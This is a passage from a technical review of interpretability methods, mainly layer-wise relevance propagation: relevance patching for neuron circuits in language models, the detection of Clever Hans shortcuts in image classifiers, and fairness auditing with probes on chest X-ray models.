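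faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure, *completeness*, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and lets the rest of the model run. Its ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit.

The standard way to find the internal parts that matter is *activation patching*. It uses two prompts, such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The procedure has three steps.

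1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one part with its value from the second prompt.
3. Record how far the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" moves.

If L is that gap and n is the part, its effect is

c(n) = L(original prompt, with n set to its value from the second prompt) − L(original prompt)

averaged over many pairs of prompts. A large effect means that the part carries information about who gave the drink. This is an intervention and not an estimate, but it needs a separate run for every part, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

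### Relevance in place of the gradient

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of L with respect to it:

ĉ(n) = (n(second prompt) − n(original prompt)) × ∂L/∂n

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire model. It is accurate only if L changes linearly between the two activations, and in deep networks L often doesn't.

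Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with ρ, the unit's relevance divided by its activation:

ĉ(n) = (n(second prompt) − n(original prompt)) × ρ(n)

The method, *relevance patching*, needs no more passes than attribution patching. On a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 would make ρ equal to the gradient, so any improvement must come from the rules for other operations. The researchers used LRP-0 for linear layers, held the divisor in each normalization step fixed, and treated each smooth activation function as multiplication by a constant. They used no special rule for attention.

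The earlier normalization step, which turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), shows why this can help. If the second prompt supplies (1, 3), the step gives (−1, 1), so patching changes the first output by −2. Attribution patching predicts no change, because the larger of two unequal numbers always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, which makes the gradient at (3, 1) practically zero. With the divisor frozen at 1, the first output is (x1 − x2)/2, which falls from 1 to −1, so relevance patching predicts the change exactly. But relevance patching can also be wrong where the gradient is right. Swapping in (6, 2) leaves the output at (1, −1), while the frozen version predicts that the first output will rise to 2.

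Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who gave what to whom, using eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation with true patching for four of these models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second. The *residual stream* is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

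| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching came closer to the measured effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. This is some of the best evidence for LRP, because the test compares relevance with a measured effect inside the model and doesn't remove any pixels or words. But the agreement was weakest on the largest model, where a correlation of 0.62 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The task also has a one-word answer and an obvious second prompt to swap in. Free-form text may not have a natural second prompt, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave that case to future work.

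### Circuits made of single neurons

Many researchers had stopped treating neurons as the parts of a circuit and instead used features from *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained models that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects, about 100 such features accounted for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

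Arora and colleagues got a very different result on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was again agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by relevance patching on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and roughly the same number of autoencoder features was needed. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

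The size of a circuit depended heavily on what counted as a neuron. A feedforward block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them with a final matrix. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing, whereas earlier work had used the block's output. Circuits built from the output were about 100 times larger.

The benefit of LRP seems to depend on the size of the parts. On a benchmark that treats whole attention heads and feedforward blocks as parts, relevance patching and a method that uses the ordinary gradient both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random choice.

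Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high relevance and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see how the answer changed. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

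Those results are hard to explain unless the neurons do something close to what their labels suggest. But the selection involved a lot of human judgment. Besides choosing the 23, the researchers removed 12 neurons by hand because these had high relevance for every task and at many positions in the text. The scores in this experiment compare each neuron with zero, so a neuron that is always on can score highly even if it has nothing to do with Dallas. The group labelled "state" also had high relevance but didn't change the top answer.

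### A method that needs no second prompt

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing method, LTP. It starts with the vector the model uses to compute the target word's logit and passes it backwards through the layers, holding the stored activations fixed. At each point this gives an "effective target", the direction an activation would have to point to raise the logit. To score a part, LTP multiplies its activation by the effective target entry by entry and sums the results.

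LTP differs from LRP less than it seems to. It has adjustable weights for the paths through a layer. By default, these weights send half of the signal in attention through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and they split the signal equally between the two factors in a gated feedforward unit. AttnLRP's equal split gives the same proportions, and LTP also handles the softmax the way AttnLRP does.

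Jantsch and colleagues checked their scores against true activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, on the task with the two names. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Over the heads with a noticeable effect, it was 0.905.

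They also removed and restored heads and neurons in order of their scores. On factual statements, LTP got a combined score of 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching. On the task with two names, LTP got 86.9, and simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did better, with 92.9. The comparison of internal parts didn't include relevance patching, so it doesn't show whether LTP or relevance patching is more accurate. LTP is clearly faster than activation patching, at least for long inputs. Attribution for a set of reading-comprehension questions took 129 seconds with LTP and 5,371 seconds with activation patching.

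### Do single neurons have readable meanings?

A list of 200 neurons explains little if nobody can say what they do. The best-known reason to doubt that anyone could was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such cases by *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts.

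In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and previously helped develop methods for studying individual neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and in the essay Cammarata blames problems in the model's architecture. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret.

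Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides more direct evidence. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in texts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

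A description based only on activation can also mislead. The automatic description of the "John" neuron, for example, doesn't mention John. Arora and colleagues computed the relevance of neurons on 10,000 addition problems and found a neuron that mattered almost exclusively when the sum ended in 7. Its automatic description was about years in texts on US presidents and history. Relevance scores revealed the role that this description missed, much as the example images in CRP separated the button channels.

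A model can be hard to read even if each of its neurons has a clear meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire technical paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. In one test on a 35-billion-parameter model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts chosen for each token raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a decision in a large model would therefore have more neurons to read.

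Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

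### When relevance and interventions disagree

Relevance divides up the output the model produced. An intervention changes a part and lets everything after it react, so the two can give different answers even when both calculations are correct. Suppose two units each have an activation of 3, and a pooling unit passes on the larger value, 3. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations gives each unit 1.5. Switching off either unit alone has no effect, because the other still supplies a 3, and switching off both lowers the output by 3, so none of these interventions changes the output by 1.5.

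Achtibat and colleagues found something similar with a photograph of a safe. A heatmap highlighted a watermark, where several channels that respond to white lettering had high relevance. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe from other features. A user who saw only the relevance scores might have concluded that the network depended on the watermark.

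Relevance scores can even have the wrong sign. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a model translate English words into French by adjusting a few neurons in its attention heads. They used LRP rules to predict each neuron's effect on the logit of the correct word, but some of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted increases lowered the logit when tested. A neuron's effect also varied nonlinearly with the size of the change, and its best setting could depend on another neuron. They therefore used the LRP scores only as a starting point and recalculated the effects as they adjusted the neurons. With this refinement, changing 64 neurons or fewer was typically enough to make a model perform one of their 12 tasks.

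Some parts of a network matter because they suppress an answer. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that LTP misses attention heads that suppress a name, because it explains one word's logit rather than its probability, which also depends on the logits of competing words. Relevance patching avoids part of this problem when it explains the difference between two logits, but someone has to know which two words to compare.

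An intervention also needs a control. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons in LLaMA 2-7B that serve a particular language. They computed each neuron's relevance on many texts and selected neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few large values for one language but not for the others. They then set the selected neurons to zero and, as a control, separately did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice tests in each language.

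| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese set clearly matters. Removing it lowered the Vietnamese score by 15 points, compared with about one point for random neurons, although English also lost nearly 11 points. The method failed this test for Chinese. Removing the "Chinese" neurons lowered the Chinese score by less than removing random ones did, and it lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese one. These figures contradict Le and Li's claim that their method beat random removal in every setting.

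In a second test, where another language model graded free-form answers from 1 to 10, the Chinese set did affect Chinese. The grade fell from 2.4 to 1.5, compared with 2.2 for random neurons, but a starting grade of 2.4 leaves little room to show a difference. The selection method may also be at fault, since Le and Li chose neurons by how unevenly their relevance was distributed, not by how large it was. Without the random sets for comparison, a drop of 1.6 points in Chinese could have been mistaken for a small success.

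## What hidden shortcuts has it found in trained models?

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason if something irrelevant accompanies that answer in its data. A model that relies on this *shortcut* can pass any test drawn from the same data. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a commission of experts had apparently verified the performance. Pfungst showed in 1911 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture.

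### The photographer's tag

The best-known shortcut that LRP has exposed also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local image features and applies a linear classifier to the summary. LRP has rules for this design too. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

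In the heatmaps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, whereas most of the Fisher vector model's relevance fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These edits need no access to the model's internals, but the heatmap helped them choose what to edit.

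The same model recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane".

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a rare shortcut is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to view only a few from each group. For a class of n images, it works as follows.

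1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the k most similar ones, where k is about log(n). Set w_ij to 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and to 0 if not.
4. Count each heatmap's links, d_i = Σ_j w_ij. Put the counts on the diagonal of a matrix D and compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W contains the w_ij.
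5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
6. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign heatmaps to groups, then inspect examples from each group.

The jump is informative because L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the rest. With four separate groups, four eigenvalues are zero. A few stray links between groups raise some of them slightly, but a gap remains before the fifth. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L.)

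This produced four groups for the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The other two contained pictures with the tag, in portrait and landscape format. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't separate out the tagged ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needs square inputs, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this mostly produced strips of plain blue, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output.

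A person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, and the groups may not separate. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets in which a planted shortcut almost always matched the class. Some combinations of class and shortcut had only eight training images. They report that SpRAy struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex features.

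### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many systems reuse a model that learned to represent images without class labels. A shortcut in that model can affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

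These models have no class logit to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why a model treats two images as similar. If Φ_k(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity of x and x′ is Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′). Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP heatmap for every k in both images and combines them:

R_ii′ = Σ_k R_i(Φ_k(x)) × R_i′(Φ_k(x′))

A high score means that part i of one image and part i′ of the other jointly make the two images similar.

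They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays from two sources. It made no mistakes on the scans from one source, which were all negative. On the more varied second source, it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative test scans, though that was only ten of 25. BiLRP showed that the model treated two COVID-positive scans as similar because both had text printed on them, which would explain the false alarms.

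The evidence is stronger for CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP was developed. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted the logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of fish by the people in them. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points, compared with 2 points for a network trained with labels.

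Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a model that detects factory defects by comparing each picture pixel by pixel with pictures of defect-free products. LRP traced part of its scores to fine-grained noise in the background. Switching to a better resizing method, which smooths out this noise, raised the share of defects the model missed from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found many shortcuts in models of this kind and reduced them by combining several models.

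### Repairing the model or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. In CLIP, they deleted the channels of an early layer that responded most to text. For defect detection, they blurred the input. The table gives accuracy for CLIP and the F1 score for the other two models. The F1 score accounts for both missed defects and false alarms. "Changed data" means the added logo or the new resizing method.

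| Model | Original data | Changed data | Original data, after repair | Changed data, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Pixel comparison, defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The repairs recovered nearly all the lost performance without harming results on the original data. They were also simple, because each shortcut was easy to separate from the real evidence.

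*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposed a more general repair, Class Artifact Compensation, and applied it along with SpRAy to large collections that included ImageNet and photographs of skin lesions. One version finds the direction v, of length 1, in which a layer's activations differ between images with and without the shortcut. It then replaces each image's activations a with

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

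where z is the average for images without the shortcut. If a is (3, 5), v is (0, 1) and z is (2, 1), the result is (3, 1), so the shortcut's component takes its usual value and the rest stays the same. Delzer and Bender point out that this can also damage legitimate evidence, unless that evidence lies at right angles to v.

In their comparison of five repair methods, those based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use relevance scores. It alters each training image until the model changes its answer, then a person judges whether the altered image really belongs to a new class. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data under its original label. Bender helped develop this method, so others need to confirm the result.

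Another option is to clean the data and train again. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every handwritten "6" in a training set. Their method describes each image as a sum of stroke-like patterns, assigns relevance to the patterns and deletes those that overlap the mark. On a test set with marks spread evenly over all digits, the retrained networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. Deleting pixels chosen by LRP worked less well, partly because it left unnatural gaps. But the researchers gave every method the position of the mark, so the experiment tests how well the methods remove a mark, not whether they can find one.

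### Planting a shortcut to see who notices

The horse tag and aeroplane padding examples show that relevance can lead people to real flaws, but not how many flaws it misses, because nobody knows how many the models had. Researchers can measure this by planting a shortcut themselves.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used the background of the picture as a planted shortcut. Heatmaps from many methods, including versions of LRP, highlighted the background. But people who used heatmaps to decide whether to recommend the model were uncertain and didn't convincingly reject it.

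Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know to look for. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods but not LRP.

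On images containing the tag, the flawed models' heatmaps usually marked it, but the sound models' heatmaps also marked it to a fair extent, even though those models didn't rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the tag, the heatmaps had nothing to mark, and the researchers concluded that the heatmaps gave no clear warning.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. About half of these people had trained a machine learning model. The table shows the median rating they gave a flawed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

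| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model, even after a warning. Only people who had received both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

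Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) challenge the horse-tag story more directly in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They then computed heatmaps with five methods, including two LRP rules with the parameters Lapuschkin and colleagues had used.

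On test pictures with a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average relevance per pixel, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. For LRP-ε, the presence of a watermark explained 67% of the variation in this measure, while the version of the training data explained only 3%. A user would see a bright watermark in both cases and could easily suspect a sound network of relying on it.

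Some of that relevance may be accurate. A network can use an uninformative watermark to work out what lies beneath it, and a watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have helped to distinguish evidence for "dog" from interference. But inverting the colour code, so that bright pixels had low values, made LRP-ε give the watermark less relevance than the same area without it. This suggests that the watermark's brightness mattered more than what the network had learned about it. A bright spot on a heatmap therefore needs a test like the one with the sports car before it counts as a finding.

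### Finding the same flaws with queries

Input-output methods could probably have found the horse tag too. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector model's answer, so an occlusion heatmap should have marked it. SpRAy can also cluster occlusion heatmaps, since only its first step uses LRP. At the speeds Samek and colleagues measured on VGG-16, computing a heatmap for each of the 9,963 photographs would take less than a minute with LRP and about 70 minutes with occlusion, which is still practical. As Adebayo and colleagues note, Ribeiro and colleagues had already used LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow in the background.

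LRP may not be faster than occlusion for explaining the similarity between two images. BiLRP needs a separate backward pass for every number in the representation. Occlusion with 49 patches per image would take 100 runs of the model to cover every pair of patches between the two images, because each altered image goes through the model only once.

Comparing accuracy between groups is even easier, but someone has to know which groups to compare. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' data, the accuracy for horses didn't stand out from that for other classes. Splitting the horse pictures into those with and without the tag exposed the problem, but only once they knew about the tag. Accuracy by source revealed the false alarms in the COVID-19 classifier because Kauffmann and colleagues knew where each scan came from. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a test set with evenly distributed watermarks exposed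 the shortcut much more clearly than the heatmaps did. The network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random dog picture above a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Medical researchers also use tests that don't require guessing the shortcut, such as trying the model at other hospitals or hiding the part of the image that ought to matter. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites a study in which pneumonia detection performance varied substantially between hospital systems. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), on shortcuts in clinical speech recordings, describes a test by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays didn't affect how well certain models classified COVID-19. Hiding part of the image takes one extra run per image and shows that something is wrong, but not which shortcut is responsible.

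*Mask of Truth* hid regions of images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but none in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. A model could still be using the wrong feature within the right part of the eye. Hiding regions would not reveal this, and a heatmap that highlights that part would look reassuring.

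## What can internals show about fairness that inputs and outputs cannot?

A shortcut becomes a fairness problem when it is correlated with sex, race or another *protected attribute*, a characteristic that a decision should not, or legally may not, depend on. The horse tag harmed nobody, but a network that infers a patient's race from an X-ray may miss disease more often in one group than in another. Whether the network's internals help an auditor depends on what the auditor wants to know.

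### Four questions about one lender

An auditor could ask four things about a lender's model.

- Do its decisions or its errors differ between groups?
- Does a decision depend on a protected attribute?
- Does it depend on a *proxy*, a permitted input (or a combination of them) that carries information about a protected attribute?
- If there is such a dependence, is it justified?

For the question about groups there are standard measures. Let A be a person's group, Ŷ the decision (1 for approval) and Y what would really happen (1 for repayment). *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

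P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

*Equalized odds* requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

A model can meet one condition and fail the other, as in this invented example with 100 applicants of each sex.

| Approved | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who would repay | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
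| Of those who would default | 2 of 20 | 5 of 50 |
| Of all applicants | 74 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In both groups, the lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails because a larger share of the men would repay. The ratio of the approval rates is 50/74, or about 0.68. Under US employment law, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022).

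Measuring either condition requires the model's outputs and each person's group, but not the model's weights. Equalized odds also requires the true outcomes. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and looking inside the network wouldn't reveal that either.

Queries are often enough to answer the second question too. If sex is an input, the auditor can change it and run the model again. For text, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers swap the words that signal a social group and compare the outputs. This works less well when nobody knows how to edit the attribute. For example, a chest X-ray has no equivalent of a word that signals race, and a proxy can be spread over a hundred inputs.

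The law draws similar distinctions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods*, El-Sharif (2022) explains that European law treats less favourable treatment as direct discrimination when it is based on a prohibited ground, and as indirect discrimination when it results from a seemingly neutral criterion. An employer can defend a neutral criterion as a business necessity. Kirat and colleagues add that in the US the person complaining must identify exactly which practice causes the disparity, a requirement with no equivalent in Europe. Knowing why a model treats two groups differently can therefore matter in court even when the difference is undisputed.

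### What an auditor could gain from the weights

With access to the internals, an auditor can in principle find the layer or unit where a difference between groups arises, and detect a protected attribute that the network has reconstructed from other inputs. The auditor can also separate paths through the network whose effects cancel in the output, and examine the computation behind a real decision instead of relying only on the altered cases that someone thought to try. For *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles on explanations and fairness. They note that LIME, SHAP and similar methods provide little information about how a model reaches its decisions, and that only model-specific explanations may be able to show whether that process is fair.

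The two-input network shows how LRP-0 can miss the influence of a protected attribute. Let x1 be a protected attribute, 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let x2 be a legitimate measure. For a member with an x2 of 2, setting x1 to zero lowers the score from 5 to 4, so group membership decides the case if the lender approves scores above 4.5. Yet LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of zero, which leaves it blank in the heatmap.

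Explaining a non-member's score doesn't help, because their x1 is 0 and so its relevance under LRP-0 is also zero. The auditor would see no relevance for the protected attribute in either applicant, even though one extra query would reveal that the score depends on it.

But queries can miss it as well, if the auditor picks the wrong applicants.

| x2 | Score if x1 = 1 | Score if x1 = 0 | Effect of membership |
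|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Someone who tested only applicants with an x2 of 0 would conclude that membership has no effect. But in the hidden units, x1 receives +2 through h1 and −2 through h2, and two large amounts that happen to cancel are a good reason to test other applicants. The internals add something here only for an auditor who looks at the separate routes, because the usual heatmap adds them up.

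### Race in an X-ray

Medical images are the clearest case of an attribute that networks can detect and people can't. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans, and that the ability carried over to data from other sources. The researchers looked for an obvious proxy and found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, while the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass index. For mammograms, age and tissue density together gave 0.61, and the images gave 0.81.

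In the preprint *Reading Race* (2021), a team that included four radiologists looked through a random sample of saliency maps and found no pattern that could explain the predictions. These heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but here those locations didn't explain it.

Researchers can also use a *probe*. They freeze a network trained to detect disease, then train a small classifier to predict the patient's sex, age or race from the activations of the network's last hidden layer. If the classifier succeeds, the network has *encoded* the attribute. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes such a test on 480 chest X-rays, in which the model encoded more about sex, age and race than three experienced radiologists could tell from the same images.

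A network might encode a protected attribute, such as a patient's sex, without using it in the diagnosis, just as a doctor can notice a patient's accent and ignore it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

Ranking fairness risks by how easily a probe can read each attribute can put them in the wrong order. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a probe on a chest X-ray model reached an AUC of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race. The gaps in diagnostic performance were in the opposite order, at 1.6 for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race.

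In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on one collection of chest X-rays, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well a probe could recover the attribute and how much error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded age more strongly also had larger gaps between age groups when deciding whether a scan was free of disease (a correlation of 0.82). The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs.

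A correlation across models doesn't prove that the encoding causes the gap, and Yang and colleagues say that a model may encode an attribute without using it. They also tried training methods that correct for demographic shortcuts, one of which removes group information from the hidden layers. Some of these methods closed the gap in missed cases of an enlarged heart while keeping overall accuracy about the same, which makes a causal link more plausible. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* turns the same idea into a procedure that correlates a model's encoding of an attribute with its fairness measures.

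All of this still requires the outputs, because nobody can calculate a gap in error rates from a probe. But outputs from one hospital don't reliably show whether a model will be fair elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from other institutions, the correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for one combination of disease and attribute to −0.50 for another, and it was negative in five of the 16 combinations. The models that stayed fair at other institutions were often the ones that encoded the least demographic information.

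This is the best evidence here for examining a model's internals. A hospital trying to choose a model that will treat its patients fairly may not yet have enough data to measure error rates by group, and a probe on the developer's data could help it decide. However, the method is unrelated to relevance propagation, and the developer still needs to know each patient's group.

### Relevance maps of faces and brain scans

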